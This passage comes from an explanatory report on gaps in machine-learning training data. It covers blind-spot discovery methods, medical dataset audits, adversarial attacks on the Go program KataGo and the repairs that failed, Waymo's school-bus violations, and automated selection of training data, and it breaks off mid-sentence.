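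Toxicity filters can also remove text that isn't toxic. The filters Deas and colleagues tested gave lower scores to African American English, so using them to make a model safer could leave it worse at understanding speakers of the dialect.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) removed text about AI from training data to test whether reading about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. The filter was meant to remove too much rather than too little, and it flagged 9.3% of the main training data. The resulting models scored about the same on standard tests of ability as the others in the study. Nobody could have noticed the gap from those scores alone, just as nobody could tell from average weather scores which models had trained without strong cyclones.

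## Why ordinary tests miss a gap, and how gaps are found

The cyclone experiment exposed a gap because the researchers knew which storms they had removed and had other strong storms to test on. Developers usually have neither advantage. They collect one dataset and split it at random, so the test portion has the same gaps as the training portion.

Even when a test set includes a few examples of a kind of case the model can't handle, the failures are easy to overlook. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labelled photographs, and the model always fails on one kind of case, which appears in 40 of them. A test set made from a fifth of the photographs will contain about eight of the 40. If the model is 95% accurate, those eight errors will be hidden among about 1,000 others. Splitting the data differently won't help, because every split draws on the same photographs.

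A model can also score well on a held-out test by using a shortcut. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a skin-cancer model that learned to associate the marks clinicians draw on skin with malignant lesions. It produced 40% more false positives when marks were present. But if marks and cancer occur together in the test set as they did in training, relying on the marks raises the model's score. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends checking test data for bias as well as training data.

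Reporting results by group helps reveal gaps when someone has recorded the groups. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites chest X-ray studies in which the share of sick patients a model detected differed between racial groups by more than 28 percentage points in some cohorts.

Testing a system on data from another hospital or country can reveal gaps in the original dataset, unless the new data has the same gaps. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* explains that developers can find bias in part of a test set by comparing it with the whole. To find bias in the whole set, they need a good estimate of the mix of images the system will receive in use, and that estimate has to come from outside the dataset.

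Such testing can be scarce even for products already on sale. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, to only 34 of the devices that US regulators had cleared by December 2025. Most of the studies Lunde found were observational, with small and homogeneous groups of patients. Manufacturers may have tested the remaining devices on outside data without registering a trial.

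### Searching among confident answers

Developers often look for errors among the answers a model is least sure of, so they miss the errors it makes confidently. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts who will fail a maths course from how students use its online videos. Most past students already knew much of the material, so those who spent little time on the videos usually passed. A new student spends little time on them because he is struggling. The model confidently predicts that he will pass, so the teachers don't step in, and he fails.

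The researchers also trained models on real data from three university courses with 147 to 292 students each. A neural network often made predictions with nearly complete confidence, although its accuracy was not high. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, made much less confident predictions about students who were not in its training data. A model's confidence can therefore depend on its type as well as its accuracy.

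Lakkaraju and colleagues designed a search for errors that a model makes with high confidence. The search needs no access to the training data or the model's inner workings. The user picks a class for which false positives are harmful, and a minimum confidence. In their experiment with pet pictures, the search covered those that the model had labelled as cats with more than 65% confidence. A person could check only a fifth of them, so the method had to select which ones.

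The first step sorts the pictures into groups, each with a short description of the features its pictures share. A program lists common combinations of features, then repeatedly picks one that covers many of the remaining pictures. It favours groups whose pictures resemble each other and received similar confidence scores. If the model is wrong about one picture in such a group, it is probably wrong about others for the same reason.

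The second step decides which group to check next. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The method could keep checking the group that has produced the most errors so far, but a group it has barely checked might contain more. After trying every group once, it picks the group with the highest value of

share of checked pictures that were errors + √(2 ln T / n)

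T is the total number of pictures checked, and n is the number checked in that group. Suppose a person has checked 40 pictures. Twenty were from one group, with 12 errors, and five were from another, with two errors. The first group scores 0.60 + 0.61 = 1.21 and the second scores 0.40 + 1.21 = 1.61, so the next picture comes from the second group, even though its error rate so far is lower.

A group of pictures has a limited number of errors to find, unlike a slot machine, whose payouts don't run out. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give old results less weight as the number of unchecked pictures in a group falls. If a group had 50 unchecked pictures when an earlier result was recorded and has 25 now, that result counts half as much.

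The researchers tested the method on a model whose training data contained only black dogs and cats of other colours. The search often checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and seldom checked white cats, which were included. It did better than checking pictures at random, starting with those the model was least confident about, or choosing those least similar to the training data, even though that last method requires access to the training data. In tests on text, the researchers' rule for choosing groups also beat the alternatives on two datasets, but an existing rule did slightly better on a third.

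The search assumes that errors cluster and that the recorded features distinguish the clusters. If either assumption fails, the search may do no better than checking at random. The pictures being searched must also include the kind missing from training. They did here because the researchers had removed black cats and lighter dogs only from the training half of their data. In practice, people have to collect inputs from actual use and label the ones the method selects.

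### Clustering known errors

If people have labelled a set of test images, a program can look for an image classifier's blind spots by comparing its answers with the labels. The classifier converts each image into a long list of numbers before it gives an answer, and images that it treats as similar get similar lists. Blind-spot discovery methods group images by these lists, or by lists from another model, and report the groups with many errors. A person then has to work out what the images in each group have in common.

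PlaneSpot, for example, compresses each list to two numbers and adds the classifier's confidence as a third. It then clusters the images and ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. Spotlight also uses the classifier's lists, while Domino takes its lists from CLIP, a separate model trained on images and their captions.

These methods are hard to evaluate because nobody has a complete list of a real model's blind spots. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, which introduced PlaneSpot, addressed this problem with a test called SpotCheck. The researchers generated pictures of simple shapes and trained 100 networks to detect squares, planting one to three blind spots in each. The networks were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

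A method counted as finding a blind spot if it returned clusters that each lay at least 80% inside the blind spot and together covered at least 80% of it. The researchers then planted blind spots in networks trained on real photographs. They lowered both thresholds to 50% for this test because the task was harder.

| Method | Blind spots found, artificial images | False reports, artificial images | Blind spots found, photographs |
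|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even the best method missed about half of the planted blind spots in photographs. The methods generally did worse when a network had more blind spots, partly because they often merged several into one cluster. They were also worse at finding narrow blind spots, such as elephants with people, than broad ones, such as zebras. Fixing only the blind spots that are found can make the missed ones worse, since the study cites earlier work in which correcting one blind spot often made a model worse on others.

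The researchers planted the blind spots by giving training images the wrong labels, because this worked most reliably. Wrong labels teach a network to give the wrong answer for the whole group, whereas a network that has seen no examples of a group may still get some of them right, as the pet classifier did with light dogs and dark cats. Its errors could therefore be more scattered and harder to cluster. The study leaves open whether natural blind spots differ from planted ones, so the discovery rates may be too optimistic for data gaps.

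### From a cluster to a correct description

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether the clusters help people see what data to collect, which developers have to know before they can collect more. They recruited 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning and showed each of them 12 sets of 20 photographs. Each set showed one kind of object, such as trains or broccoli. Some sets came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors. The students described where the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza".

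The researchers then looked for more photographs that matched each description. For 136 of the 180 descriptions, they found at least 15, which was enough to test the model. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was more than 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that kind of object in general.

| Photographs shown | Correct descriptions |
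|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot recovered the most planted blind spots but scored lower than Domino here, which suggests that the method that recovers the most isn't necessarily the most useful to people, though the difference in scores could be chance.

Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted the photographs well. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as all the descriptions based on Domino and PlaneSpot. Because these methods select errors, they can also make a whole category look worse than it is. If a model correctly handles 90% of photographs of zebras with people, a method could return only the 10% that the model gets wrong. Someone looking at that cluster would see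 a clear theme and might conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people.

Three students saw each set. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot sets, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. Johnson and colleagues recommend checking a description on new examples before acting on it, and suggest that tools look for examples that contradict it. Without that check, a company might spend months photographing stop signs in snow when its model already handles snow well.

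Software can write the descriptions too. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which machine-written descriptions were often nonsensical, but language models have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence about current ones. A language model can now suggest a weakness, write or retrieve inputs that should reveal it, and revise the suggestion after seeing the results. It can also suggest cases that nobody has collected, whereas clustering can only sort the images it is given. But the model's suggestions depend on its own training data, which may also have gaps. Each new input also needs a correct answer, and a weakness that software proposes needs the same check on fresh examples as one that a student proposes.

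### Checking medical data before training

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed G-AUDIT, which checks a dataset for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *npj Digital Medicine* published the work, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), which gives the example of skin photographs from two clinics with different cameras. One clinic mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer and often put rulers in its photographs, while the other was a general practice with far fewer cancers. A model trained on these photographs could therefore use the camera or the ruler as a shortcut for predicting cancer.

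G-AUDIT measures two things about each recorded attribute, such as the clinic or the patient's age. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis:

utility = uncertainty about the diagnosis − uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known

Suppose two clinics each supplied 1,000 photographs, and cancer appeared in 80% of those from one clinic and 20% of those from the other. Half of all the photographs show cancer, so the uncertainty about any one photograph is 1 bit, as with a coin toss. Knowing the clinic reduces it to about 0.72 bits, so the utility is about 0.28 bits before G-AUDIT adjusts for chance. If the same percentage of photographs showed cancer at both clinics, the utility would be zero.

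Detectability is how well a model can predict the attribute from the photograph. A diagnostic model is usually given only the photograph, so it can't use the clinic as a shortcut unless the clinic leaves a visible trace. To measure detectability, the researchers train a network to predict the attribute. That network might predict the clinic by recognising cancer, so they train separate networks on the malignant and the benign photographs. An attribute that scores high on both measures is a possible shortcut.

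Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin photographs. These are some of the results:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers had resized every photograph to the same dimensions, but a network could still often predict the original height. The original height probably matters because it indicates which camera or clinic a photograph came from.

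To estimate the possible harm, the researchers added an artificial mark to the photographs and varied how closely it matched the diagnosis. They then reversed the relationship in the test, so that a mark that had accompanied cancer in training now accompanied benign lesions. When the mark had been about as informative as the year or image height, the chance that a model ranked a random malignant lesion above a random benign one fell by about 20 percentage points. This is a worst case, since the mark was fully visible and the reversal was complete. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier version of the method, for images, against hundreds of trained models. It reliably identified nearly imperceptible marks that had biased the models, which is evidence that the method detects real shortcuts.

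G-AUDIT looks for misleading associations, which are only one kind of gap. Skin colour had a utility of zero because it carried almost no information about the diagnosis in this dataset, but a model trained on the data could still work better on some skin colours than others. If nearly all the patients had light skin, for example, the utility of skin colour would also be close to zero, and the model could do badly on dark skin. The method also can't flag rulers unless someone has recorded which photographs contain them.

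A high score on both measures doesn't prove that an attribute is a harmful shortcut. In intensive-care records of 34,386 patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. A missing reading could reflect the patient's condition or just one hospital's routine. No one can tell which from the scores alone, so Drenkow and colleagues say that people who know the field still have to decide whether a model should use the attribute.

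Games avoid some of these difficulties because a program can generate new positions by playing, and the rules determine who won. Researchers could therefore find a weakness in top Go programs without collecting games or asking people for labels.

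## Filling a gap with chosen data: Go programs and school buses

The obvious way to fix a gap in training data is to add examples of what was missing. Researchers have closely studied one such fix in KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Its developer added examples of a weakness that others had found, but the researchers could still train new opponents to beat it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has had similar trouble stopping its cars from passing school buses, though it is much less clear that missing data was the cause.

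### Learning from games against itself

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it, so judging which groups are safe is much of the skill.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) explains that KataGo learned by self-play, with the program playing both sides of each game. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, a search uses these outputs to explore likely continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network would alone. After the games, training adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates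 closer to the actual results. The improved network then plays the next games.

Self-play needs no collected or labelled games, but the training distribution then depends on how the program itself tends to play. If neither side ever tries a particular line of attack, the data doesn't show how it would have turned out, just as a lender's records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

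In theory, an idealised form of self-play eventually produces a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, so it might have come close to such a strategy. Wang and colleagues tested this by training other programs solely to beat it.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

These programs, called adversaries, trained by playing against fixed copies of KataGo. The researchers trained each adversary only on data from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When an adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Each adversary started from random play, so the researchers matched it first with early versions of KataGo and then with stronger ones.

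Training one adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

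They trained another adversary against the version with this rule, using 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It found a different weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In this report's terms, circular groups are a blind spot, and many of the positions in it are unknown unknowns.

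More search helped KataGo only a little. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

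The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. Its strategy is simple enough for a person to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

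### Three repairs that did not hold

KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried the most direct repair in December 2022, after Wang and colleagues had published an early version of their work. He made 0.08% of the self-play games start from hand-written positions in which the circular attack was already under way. He later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

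By May 2023, a version of KataGo with this repair won all 50 games against the original adversary, using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against repaired versions. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. One of the others was a nine-round arms race. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

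The other repair was a new type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes small neighbouring areas of the board and combines the results. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. It learned only from its own games and reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

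They then trained new adversaries against each repaired program:

| Repair | New attack | Visits by the repaired program | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, version of December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | Circular | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-built positions, version of May 2024 | Circular | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Circular, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
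| Same program | Circular, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Same program and attack | Circular, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Circular | 65,536 | 78% |

These win rates can't be used to rank the repairs, because the programs searched different amounts, which usually matters a lot. One attack's win rate against the program from the nine rounds fell from 81% to 4% when the program searched eight times as many positions. The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat, and attackers needed more computation than before. But 512 visits is well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play, and even at 65,536 visits, each type of repaired program lost at least 42% of games to some new attack.

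In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones in an exchange where it needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. KataGo misjudged the exchange even though its network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids. Wu added examples of this attack and of a newer circular one to the training data in February 2024. The May version lost to a circular attack with a larger, more oblong ring.

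### Why the added examples did not generalise

Each time data was added to repair the program, the repair worked against the attacks included in that data. After nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries. But it failed when the ring had a different size or location, or when the group inside it had a different shape. Human players see these as small variations on one trick, and a novice can easily learn the defence. The network seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what they have in common.

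So a description that makes sense to people can make a gap look smaller than it is. Someone who described KataGo's gap as "circular groups" could have found many circular groups in the new training data and concluded that the gap was closed.

Part of the difficulty is that each attacker trained against a repaired program that no longer changed, so the attacker could keep trying variations until one worked. Finding attacks also took a lot of computation. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries used 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a much larger and more varied set of attacks might close the gap, and they suggest looking for ways to generate one with less computation.

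The weakness also affects the vision transformer, so it isn't limited to convolutional networks. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. KataGo and the transformer use different kinds of network, but both learned by self-play. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration, so a wrong judgement about rings can persist because neither side tests it. They can't rule out a more general problem with neural networks. Their results also suggest that missing examples aren't the whole explanation, because KataGo still had the weakness after training on many rings.

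Self-play against a wider range of opponents might do better. Both research teams suggest training a population of players with different strategies, as the makers of a leading program for the video game StarCraft did, or using methods designed to approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Neither team tested either approach on Go.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Researchers could test a repair to KataGo by training a new opponent and having it play KataGo hundreds of times. There is no such quick test for a driverless car, and outsiders can't see its training data.

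In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and a stop sign extended on an arm. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of such a bus from a side street while children were getting off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past the stop arm on the bus's left side, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

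Austin, Texas, had more recorded cases because its school buses carry cameras. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter dated November 20, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The school district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined.

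Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo said in a letter of November 5 that software updates were in place. Waymo installed the new software gradually between November 5 and November 17, so some of the five cars may still have had the old version, and the violations don't prove that the new version failed.

Waymo announced a recall in early December and filed it on December 10. It covered 3,067 vehicles, which already had the update and didn't need to go to a workshop. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that high safety standards included recognising when the cars should behave better, Michigan Public reported. Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

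In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the problem to a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. Waymo's explanation doesn't mention missing data. The recall update made staying stopped take priority over clearing the road.

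### Four hours in a car park

In early December, after the update, the Austin district offered Waymo its buses and a car park for tests. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers. The session lasted four hours. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes a statement in which Waymo described the session as collecting data on different light patterns and conditions, and said it was reviewing what it had learned. The statement doesn't show whether Waymo used the recordings to train its software, to test it, or both.

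The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said there were two or three more violations afterwards. By mid-January the total had reached 24, five more in about eight weeks. That is 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. The drop is consistent with Waymo's statement that its performance had improved, but the eight weeks included school holidays, and there were too few violations to tell how much of the change came from the software.

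A test of this size couldn't have shown that the problem was solved. A car that wrongly passes one stopped bus in every 100 would still have a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of getting through 100 independent encounters without a mistake. Repeated approaches to the same seven buses in one car park are far from independent, and they include little of what happens on a street, such as other drivers going past the bus.

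One of the January violations had a different immediate cause. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a four-lane road in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the car checked with a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove on. Five vehicles with human drivers passed the same bus. The agency hasn't yet determined the probable cause of this or the similar incidents in Austin.

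On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. The inquiry will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It isn't a finding that the update failed. Waymo told Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, and Waymo vehicles could have committed violations without being cited.

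### How this compares with Waymo's crash record

Waymo has often answered its critics by citing its overall safety record. In late 2025 it said that its cars had a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers, and a twelfth as many crashes that injured pedestrians. It said in its recall report that the school bus problem had caused no collisions. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March that no child had been struck in the Austin incidents, although a Waymo car had hit a child in California in January, causing minor injuries.

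The good crash record and the school bus problem can both be real, because encounters with stopped school buses make up too little of all driving to affect the overall crash rate much. An illegal pass that hurts nobody doesn't count in the crash rate.

Comparisons with human drivers around school buses are harder to make. Hafezizadeh said the district's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, so Waymo's 24 are a very small share. An opinion column in School Transportation News calculated that one in 263 ordinary vehicles in the Austin area had illegally passed a bus, compared with one violation for every four Waymo cars. But a robotaxi may drive for most of the day, so it probably meets many more school buses than a private car. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which requires counting the times drivers stopped correctly as well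 as the times they didn't.

According to the column, only 1% of human offenders repeat the violation, while Waymo's cars had repeated it 24 times. This comparison treats the whole fleet as one driver. That is an unfair way to judge how dangerous each car is, but it makes more sense for finding systematic errors, because the cars run the same software and are likely to share its mistakes.

### What would show that training data was missing

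No investigation has established that missing training data caused the school bus violations. Waymo attributes the 2025 incidents to a software change. The feature that makes way for priority vehicles had existed before August without causing this behaviour, so a long-standing shortage of school bus examples can't by itself explain why the violations rose that autumn. A data gap could still have contributed. If the new prediction method was a trained model, its training data might have included too few examples of cars waiting for a stopped bus, but the recall report doesn't specify whether the method was trained.

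Records from inside the cars could narrow this down, because they should show whether the software had recognised the bus and its signals in each violation. If it had recognised them and still driven on, more pictures of buses probably wouldn't have helped. If it had missed them, investigators could check whether the misses clustered in particular bus models, light patterns or viewing angles, and whether those were rare in the training data.

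Even if errors were most frequent where training examples were rare, there could be another cause, since an unusual angle might also hide the lights from the cameras. For the strongest evidence, Waymo could train one version with extra examples of the suspected kind and another with the same number of extra ordinary driving examples, then test both on buses that neither had seen. The cyclone experiment was convincing because it used this control. If only the first version improved, the missing examples were a cause.

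The January 12 incident shows why investigators need to look at each case separately. The car had stopped and sent a question to the assistant, which suggests that its software hadn't identified the signals with confidence. That would make this a known unknown, and more training examples might have made the question unnecessary. But the immediate error was the assistant's, and the remedy could be better training for assistants, a clearer video feed, or a rule that the car stays stopped whenever its own sensors detect a stop arm.

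### Reweighting, simulation and synthetic data

Collecting new examples, as Waymo did in the car park, is one way to fill a gap. Importance weighting is the alternative that takes the least work, but it could help only with the kinds of bus and light pattern already in Waymo's training data.

KataGo's history suggests that giving examples of a weakness a larger share of the training games may not be enough, and that the variety of those examples matters too. In the nine-round repair, 18% of games were devoted to the known weakness, 225 times the 0.08% Wu started with, yet new circular attacks still beat the repaired program. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two repairs also used different kinds of game.

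Simulation can produce that variety. A simulator is a program that calculates what would happen in a situation someone specifies, so developers can create rare or dangerous cases without waiting for them to occur or endangering a child. Suppose seven bus models, five light patterns, four directions of approach and three kinds of weather all matter. That makes 420 combinations, far more than two cars could cover properly in four hours, but a simulator could run each one many times. As in the experiments with shapes and colours, covering most of the combinations should help the software handle the rest.

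Go is ideal for simulation because its rules are completely known and a simulated game is a real game. KataGo's data was therefore accurate, and its only gap was in which positions it included. A traffic simulator's data can have the same kind of gap, but the simulator also has to approximate how flashing lights look to a camera in low sun and how drivers and children behave near a bus. If the approximation is consistently wrong, the software learns the error, and tests in the same simulator won't reveal it. Simulated pictures would also do little to fix a fault like the one Waymo described in its recall, because the simulator would have to recreate the whole encounter, including the movements that led the software to calculate that the car was in the way.

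Synthetic data is a broader term for examples that a program generates rather than records. It includes simulator output, self-play games, and images or text from generative models, which learn from existing examples and produce new ones like them. A generative model could take photographs of buses in daylight and make versions with rain or at dusk. Such a model is less dependable for things missing from its own training data. If it has never seen a certain type of stop arm, it may leave the arm out or draw it wrongly. Even the StormGen rainfall model used a setting that specified an extreme storm, so someone already had to know which kind of case was missing.

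Generated examples also need correct labels. In Go, the final position determines who won. But if a generated picture shows a bus with its stop arm halfway out, someone has to decide whether the car should stop, and a mistake would be repeated in every picture made the same way.

Real examples are slower to collect and can be scarce, but they can include details that nobody thought to specify, such as an unusual light pattern on a special-needs bus. Whichever source developers use, they can check whether the repair generalises by leaving some variants out of training. Waymo could train on six of the seven bus models, test on the seventh, and repeat this with each model left out in turn. If the software handled the six well but failed on the seventh, it would have learned to stop for those six models but not for school buses in general.

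## Automating the choice of training data

People chose the extra Go positions for KataGo and the school buses for Waymo to record. Software can take over much of this work, and developers of language models depend on it because nobody could read the hundreds of millions of documents they select from. Some methods only suggest which examples a person should label next. In the most automated ones, an AI agent writes the whole selection program and tests it by training a model on the data it selects. The outcome still depends on the pool of available data and the objective used to rank the programs, and people usually set both.

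### Active learning

Active learning saves labelling work. People supply a few labelled examples, a larger pool of unlabelled ones and a list of possible labels. A model trains on the labelled examples and then makes predictions for the pool. Software picks the examples the model is least sure about, people label them, and the cycle repeats. A common measure is

uncertainty = 1 − the highest probability that the model gives to any label

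Suppose a spam filter gives three messages a 52%, 90% and 99% chance of being spam. Active learning has a person label the 52% message first, because the filter is least certain about it. If the 99% message is actually legitimate, but of a kind missing from the labelled examples, the person labels it last. This makes active learning a poor way to find unknown unknowns.

Language models get most of their labels from the text itself, but a similar rule can pick their training text. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing the examples with the highest loss as an early and widely used method. One drawback is that a page of random characters stays hard to predict however long a model trains on it, so this method keeps choosing it.

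### Resampling toward a target text

If people can supply a sample of the kind of text they want, software can look for more of it. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, gave each document in a pool the weight

w = probability of its words in the target / probability of its words in the pool

The software weights each document by its estimated probability in the target sample divided by its estimated probability in the pool. This is the importance weight used to correct a training distribution, with the target sample used in place of the deployment distribution. To estimate the probabilities, the software sorts words and pairs of neighbouring words into 10,000 groups and counts how often each group occurs. If a group makes up 0.2% of the target and 0.05% of the pool, each occurrence in a document multiplies that document's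 weight by four. The software then draws documents at random, with probability proportional to their weights. Selecting 100 million documents from The Pile, a public collection of text, took 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine.

The researchers used the method to choose extra training text for eight classification tasks involving scientific papers, news and reviews. Models trained on this text scored 83.8% on average, compared with 82.6% for random text and 83.5% for text that experts had picked. But people had to choose the pool and the target. When the researchers used the least suitable of the other tasks as the target, the model's score fell by 6% on average, and by 30% on one news task.

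Using words as features can also give long documents extreme weights simply because of their length, since every word multiplies the weight. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a length bias in the published method. A version that averages over a document's words reduces this bias, but it did worse on a test outside the target.

### Learned mixtures of sources

Other methods decide only how much text to take from each source. The Pile has 22 sources, including Wikipedia, computer code and medical papers, and its makers set each source's share by judgement. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses a small model to adjust these shares.

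They first trained a reference model on the original shares. They then trained another small model and measured its excess loss on each source, meaning how much worse it predicted that source than the reference model did. After each step, the software updated the shares:

new share ∝ old share × e^(excess loss)

It then rescaled the shares to add up to 100%. Suppose two sources each have a 50% share and have excess losses of 0.2 and 0.1. Their new shares are about 52.5% and 47.5%, ignoring a small smoothing step. The comparison with a reference model also solves the problem of random characters. Neither model can predict them, so their excess loss is close to zero.

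The shares, averaged over the whole run, became the training mixture for a model with 8 billion parameters. General web pages rose from 11% of the data to 61%, while scientific papers from one large archive fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model scored 6.5 percentage points higher on five tests than one trained on the original mixture, and training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. The mixture is not uniquely best, though. When the researchers used a small model with 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, the share of a different collection of web text grew the most.

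This method is designed to lower the excess loss on the worst source instead of the average, so a small source can gain a larger share of the training data even if it hardly affects the average. It helps only the sources that people have listed separately. If a dialect appears only on 0.1% of the web pages, it has no separate share for the software to raise.

*RegMix* (2024) trains many small models on different data mixtures, fits a formula that predicts the loss from each source's share, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. People choose the sources, the trial mixtures and the text used to measure the loss. In eight of the trial mixtures for The Pile, the shares of philosophy papers, medical grant abstracts and a collection of company emails all round to zero, so those runs provide almost no evidence about whether more of that text would help.

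### Influence scoring

A document's influence is how much training on it changes a model's loss on some validation text. Measuring this directly would take a separate training run for every document, so researchers estimate it.

Hao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *BLISS*, used two small models. A score model gives each document a weight, and a proxy model, which stands in for the large model, trains on the weighted documents. In simplified form, the researchers looked for

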